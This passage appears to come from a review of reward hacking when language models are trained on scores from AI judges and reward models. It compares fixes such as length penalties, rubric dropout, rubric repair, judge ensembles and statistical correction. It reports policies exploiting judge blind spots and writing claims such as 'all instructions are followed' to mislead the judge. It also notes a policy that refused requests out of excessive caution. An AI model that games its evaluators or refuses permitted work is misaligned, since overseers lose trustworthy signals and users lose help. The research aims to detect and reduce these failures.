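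Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, relied more heavily on judged feedback for its model K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model whose training ended with reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. According to the blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the model judged its own writing. Moonshot first trained it on public and in-house preference data to make it a competent critic. One copy of K2 then wrote answers, and another compared them in pairs against rubrics. The judge therefore starts with any biases in the preference data and shares blind spots with the model it trains. Zhou's small self-judging model learned to exploit such blind spots, but K2 may not have, because it was much larger and its judge used rubrics.

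### Missing control runs and unnoticed habits

No developer in these cases published a second training run that differed only in the suspect reward. DeepSeek ran such a comparison for a different reward. Its models tended to mix languages while reasoning, so it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained with the reward kept to one language, while the other mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward left maths performance unchanged and made programming slightly worse. Such a comparison is much firmer evidence than an audit after the fact. DeepSeek puts the GPU cost of training R1 at about $82,000, excluding R1-Zero and data preparation, so for that model at least, a full-scale control run need not have been prohibitively expensive.

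R1 says "I" while reasoning more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. The difference comes from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which used examples of reasoning that DeepSeek had people rewrite in a conversational first-person style. Without a control, an outside observer might wrongly attribute the difference to a reward model that favored a personal tone. DeepSeek acknowledges that the style may win unwarranted trust from users.

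Searches for judge errors also start from habits that someone has already noticed. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because a researcher had seen a few and asked for the count, and the word is unusual enough to notice and easy to search for. If a judge slightly overrated confident wrong answers, there would be no such word to look for. Benchmark scores might not fall either. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the refusals about former-state capitals didn't show in overall accuracy.

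## Attempts to remove the bias and keep the feedback

OpenAI dealt with the goblin habit partly by removing the reward signal behind it, which also removed any correct feedback that signal provided. Other researchers have tried to keep a judge's feedback and remove only the error.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

If a reward model overrates long answers, the obvious repair is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on the reward

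$$\tilde{r}(y) = r_{\text{model}}(y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}(y)}{100}$$

where $r_{\text{model}}$ is the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models in the earlier length audit. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times. TriviaQA asks short factual questions with free-form answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
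|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But the policy got more trivia questions wrong, and its stated confidence in those answers rose. Training without the penalty left both trivia accuracy and stated confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused the damage.

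Lamparth and colleagues conclude that penalising length shifted the optimisation pressure to confidence, but their evidence for the damage is better than their evidence for that explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy. They didn't test whether the penalised policies earned more reward for sounding confident. Results also varied widely across the four runs at $\lambda = 8$, where the 95 per cent interval for trivia accuracy was 29 to 52 per cent. Training without the penalty added only 12 tokens, perhaps because the researchers capped training answers at 256, so there was little length bias to remove.

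The paper also cites Miao and colleagues, who tested the same kind of penalty on three other models. The policy's win rate still fell late in training, and its remaining flaw was refusing requests out of excessive caution.

### Why the pressure moves

Length is correlated with other features of an answer, such as hedging. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about ten tokens long, which lowers the score by 0.8 points at $\lambda = 8$. Reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, so a policy trained with a length penalty raises its score in two ways by dropping the hedge.

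The covariance rule from the theory of sycophancy describes this more generally. Suppose a correction removes $c$ points of reward per unit of length. The average of any other feature $g$ then changes by roughly

$$-\beta\,c\;\text{Cov}_0(\text{length},\, g)$$

where $\beta$ is the training pressure, as before, and the covariance is over the starting model's answers. True quality obeys the same rule. Lamparth and colleagues build four cases from a version in which the features follow a normal distribution and the formula is exact. Here they are with $\beta c = 1$ and hedging as the other feature:

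| Covariance of length with hedging | Covariance of length with quality | Change in hedging | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases have the same reward model, correction and audit answers, and differ only in the starting policy. Any score on the audit answers is therefore the same in all four, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The proof assumes that the audit answers don't come from the policy, which is true of most reward-model benchmarks.

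### A correction that passed its audit

Lamparth and colleagues tested post-hoc reward calibration, a correction published by another group. It fits a smooth curve of reward against length to a large pool of answers, then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. For the test, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best.

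On AlpacaEval's everyday requests, the correction looked like a success. Across the whole pool, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on average over five reward models. But a reward model picking the best of 64 answers only compares answers to the same prompt, and there the result was different:

| Reward model | Correlation within a prompt, before | After | Win rate of corrected choices over uncorrected |
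|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

After the correction, three of the four newer models had a bias against long answers among answers to the same prompt, and it was larger than their original length bias. On grade-school maths, all four had a bias towards long answers after the correction, again larger than the original.

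Subtracting a score-versus-length curve fitted across all prompts can create a bias against longer answers, because some prompts need them. Suppose that essay requests get 500-token answers scoring 5, simple questions get 100-token answers scoring 1, and length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. The curve rises by one point per 100 tokens, so subtracting it lowers the score of a 600-token essay by a point relative to a 500-token one.

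The effect on the chosen answers was mostly small. Length-controlled win rates fell on two reward models and rose on two, and the largest loss on maths was 3.6 points of accuracy, for the AllenAI model. Lamparth and colleagues ran the correction at its default strength, although its designers had found that a stronger setting worked better on one benchmark. Fein and colleagues' nulling, which deletes a length direction from the reward model's internal numbers, won more than half its comparisons with four of the five reward models. The two teams share some members.

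The paper surveys 30 published attempts to correct such biases. In five, the policy's true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't track other unwanted features, and the remaining thirteen didn't measure true quality. The researchers recommend testing any correction on at least two starting models, by best-of-n selection or a short training run, and recording length, confidence and sycophancy.

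Correcting several biases at once leaves the policy fewer biased features to exploit, but this works only for biases that someone has listed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five, including length, exclamation marks and bold text. The paper notes that the fixed list is a limitation and that the AI judges it used for evaluation may have similar biases.

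### Leaving out part of the rubric at random

After seeing their training judge's scores drift away from Claude's, Yang, Guo and colleagues used rubric dropout, which leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the score at each training step. The method doesn't try to identify the bias. They score all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, because GRPO couldn't compare them otherwise. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

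Dropout makes it less reliable to score by exploiting one criterion. If each criterion $k$ drops out with probability $f$, the variance this adds to an answer's lead over its group is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k (w_k\,\delta_k)^2$$

where $w_k$ is the criterion's weight and $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict minus the group's average verdict. Take two answers that each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth a point each. With $f = 0.5$, both keep an average lead of 2. The standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so training gets a noisier signal about the first. The average lead shrinks by the same factor for every answer, which means that dropout doesn't correct the judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer the formula only as an intuition.

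They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics and tested them on outside benchmarks, the harder part of HealthBench and ResearchQA, a set of research questions. These are Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy | Benchmark | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
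| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Yang, Guo and colleagues recommend dropping 30 to 50 per cent of the rubric. When they compared dropout rates on medical tasks with an 8B model, 50 per cent did best. At 60 per cent, the model scored half a point lower than with no dropout, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

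The science gains look real, but the medical gains may be due to chance. Nearly every setting was run only once. The exception was 50 per cent dropout on the 4B medical policy, which was run twice and scored 26.2 and 23.1. The table shows the higher score, and the lower one is no better than training without dropout.

Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30 per cent dropout and 16.4 points with 50 per cent. The peaks were close, at 67.5, 69.4 and 69.8 respectively. A developer who used occasional grading by a stronger judge to stop ordinary training at its peak would have had a much better policy than dropout gave at the end.

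Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, dropping each criterion independently with a 50% chance removes the requirement only about one time in eight. Block dropout, which drops similar criteria together, removes it half the time. It added between 0.8 and 2.8 points in the reported comparisons, but the 2.8 comes from the second pair of 4B medical runs. In the first pair, block dropout did 1.1 points worse.

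### Repairing the rubric before training

A policy can also earn points because the rubric left something out, and then the rubric has to change. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of instruction following, policies had begun to write sentences such as "all instructions are followed" that misled the judge, much like the self-praise in Wang and colleagues' planted-bias runs. The researchers added, by hand, two criteria to every prompt telling the judge to look for such claims, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

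Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the search for gaps in rubrics. One model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France, the model might write that the capital is Paris, which is in Asia. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault is serious, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the change. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

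The researchers measured how often each method's rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. The repaired rubrics did so 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 for the best existing method and 70.1 for rubrics written in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. When the attacking model only described possible faults without writing an answer, the figure was 71.7 per cent.

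They then trained three small policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 chat prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. For Qwen3-4B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.4 per cent, against 42.2 for the next best method. GPT-4.1 graded the policies and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria, so the experiment would not have detected a bias common to both. Yang, Zhang and colleagues warn that if the judge that confirms faults makes mistakes, these can end up in the repaired rubric. A policy may also find faults that the attacking model never tried, because it searches for thousands of steps.

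### Several judges at once

Averaging the scores of several judges can remove only the errors they don't share. If each judge's bias varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the biases of any two judges correlate at 0.5, the bias of a five-judge average has a standard deviation of 0.077. Adding more judges could not reduce it below 0.071. The title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues states the result for reward models, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

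*Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026), a different paper from Soumik's audit, uses a group of judges as the training reward and makes their disagreement part of the signal. It reports that the choice of judge changes the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same. Disagreement is a useful warning when one judge is wrong and the others aren't, but not when all of them favor the same wrong answer, and training pushes the policy toward such answers. Zhou's panel of three judges failed in this way once a policy was trained on its verdicts.

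### Making judged reward depend on a check

Ground truth can limit a judge's errors where it is available. In the planted-error runs, the true checker did this by scoring one step in ten. Judges that commit to an answer first also use ground truth this way, as does distillation that weights a teacher's grades by the final result. A simpler design is gating, which gives an answer judged reward only after it passes a check.

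*Learning What to Change* (2026) applies gating to AI agents for education, which use tools to change stored records. A program checks the agent's actions and sets the whole reward to zero if it finds a critical violation. Otherwise the reward is

$$R = 0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J$$

where $T$ scores the effects of the tools, $P$ scores the order of the steps, and $J$ is a judge's score for the quality of the content, all between 0 and 1. An agent with $T = P = 0.5$ and a perfect mark from the judge gets 0.65. One with $T = P = 0.8$ and only 0.5 from the judge gets 0.71, so fluent writing can't make up for much worse work.

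This protection weakens as the policy improves, because the 30 per cent weight limits the judge's influence only while answers in a group differ on the checks. Once every answer passes all the checks, $T$ and $P$ are the same for each answer and only $J$ differs. If the judge gives marks of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages are exactly what they would be if the judge's mark were the whole reward.

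*V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, combines a rubric score with a reward for the right final answer. An answer loses both kinds of credit if it contains one of the listed serious mistakes. But a language model checks for these mistakes without seeing the image, so a false alarm can leave a correct answer with no credit.

Stricter gates make reward rarer, which brings back the problem that richer feedback was meant to solve. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) calls a reward "exponentially sparse" if it requires every criterion to pass. If a policy meets each of twelve criteria 80 per cent of the time, independently, it meets all twelve in about 7 per cent of attempts. In 57 per cent of GRPO groups of eight, no answer would pass and the policy would learn nothing.

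### Correcting many judged scores with a few true ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap, possibly biased labels with a few trusted ones. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to evaluation with AI judges and cites a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues as its origin. The basic estimate of average quality is

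$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(y_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h_j - f(y_j)\big)$$

where $f$ is the judge's score, $h$ is a trusted score such as a careful person's, $N$ is the large number of answers that only the judge has scored, and $n$ is the small number that both have scored. The second term estimates the judge's average error, and adding it removes the bias.

A single correction for all answers would do nothing in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average anyway. The correction has to differ between kinds of answer. Suppose a judge scores 5,000 long and 5,000 short answers, and people also score another 100 of each:

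| | Judge, 5,000 answers | Judge, 100 checked | People, same 100 | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.58 |
| Short | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.63 |

The judge puts long answers ahead by 0.08, and the corrected scores put short answers ahead by 0.05. The reversal is more reliable the more closely the judge's scores match people's. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the judge's 0.25, and the differences between the two scores for the same answer 0.2, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 0.029. People's scores alone would give a standard error of 0.042, so adding the judge's 10,000 scores improves precision roughly as much as doubling the number of human labels. With 400 checked answers of each kind, the standard error would fall to 0.015 and the reversal would be fairly certain.

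If the judge's scores barely track people's, the differences between them vary as much as people's scores do, and the judge adds nothing. The correction also covers only the features used to group the answers. Grouping by length, for example, doesn't correct for a judge that overrates confident answers among those of the same length, and a policy trained on the corrected scores could shift towards confident answers.

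Researchers have begun to use such corrections in training. *ABC-Align* (2026) is subtitled "Prediction-Powered Alignment with Adaptive Bias Control", and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) presents a method intended to give unbiased updates from noisy rewards. Correcting training is harder than correcting an evaluation because the policy changes, so a correction estimated on the starting model's answers goes out of date. The checked answers must be a random sample of what the policy currently writes. Estimating a new correction every 50 steps of a 600-step run, with 100 answers of each kind, would take 2,400 human labels for this one bias.
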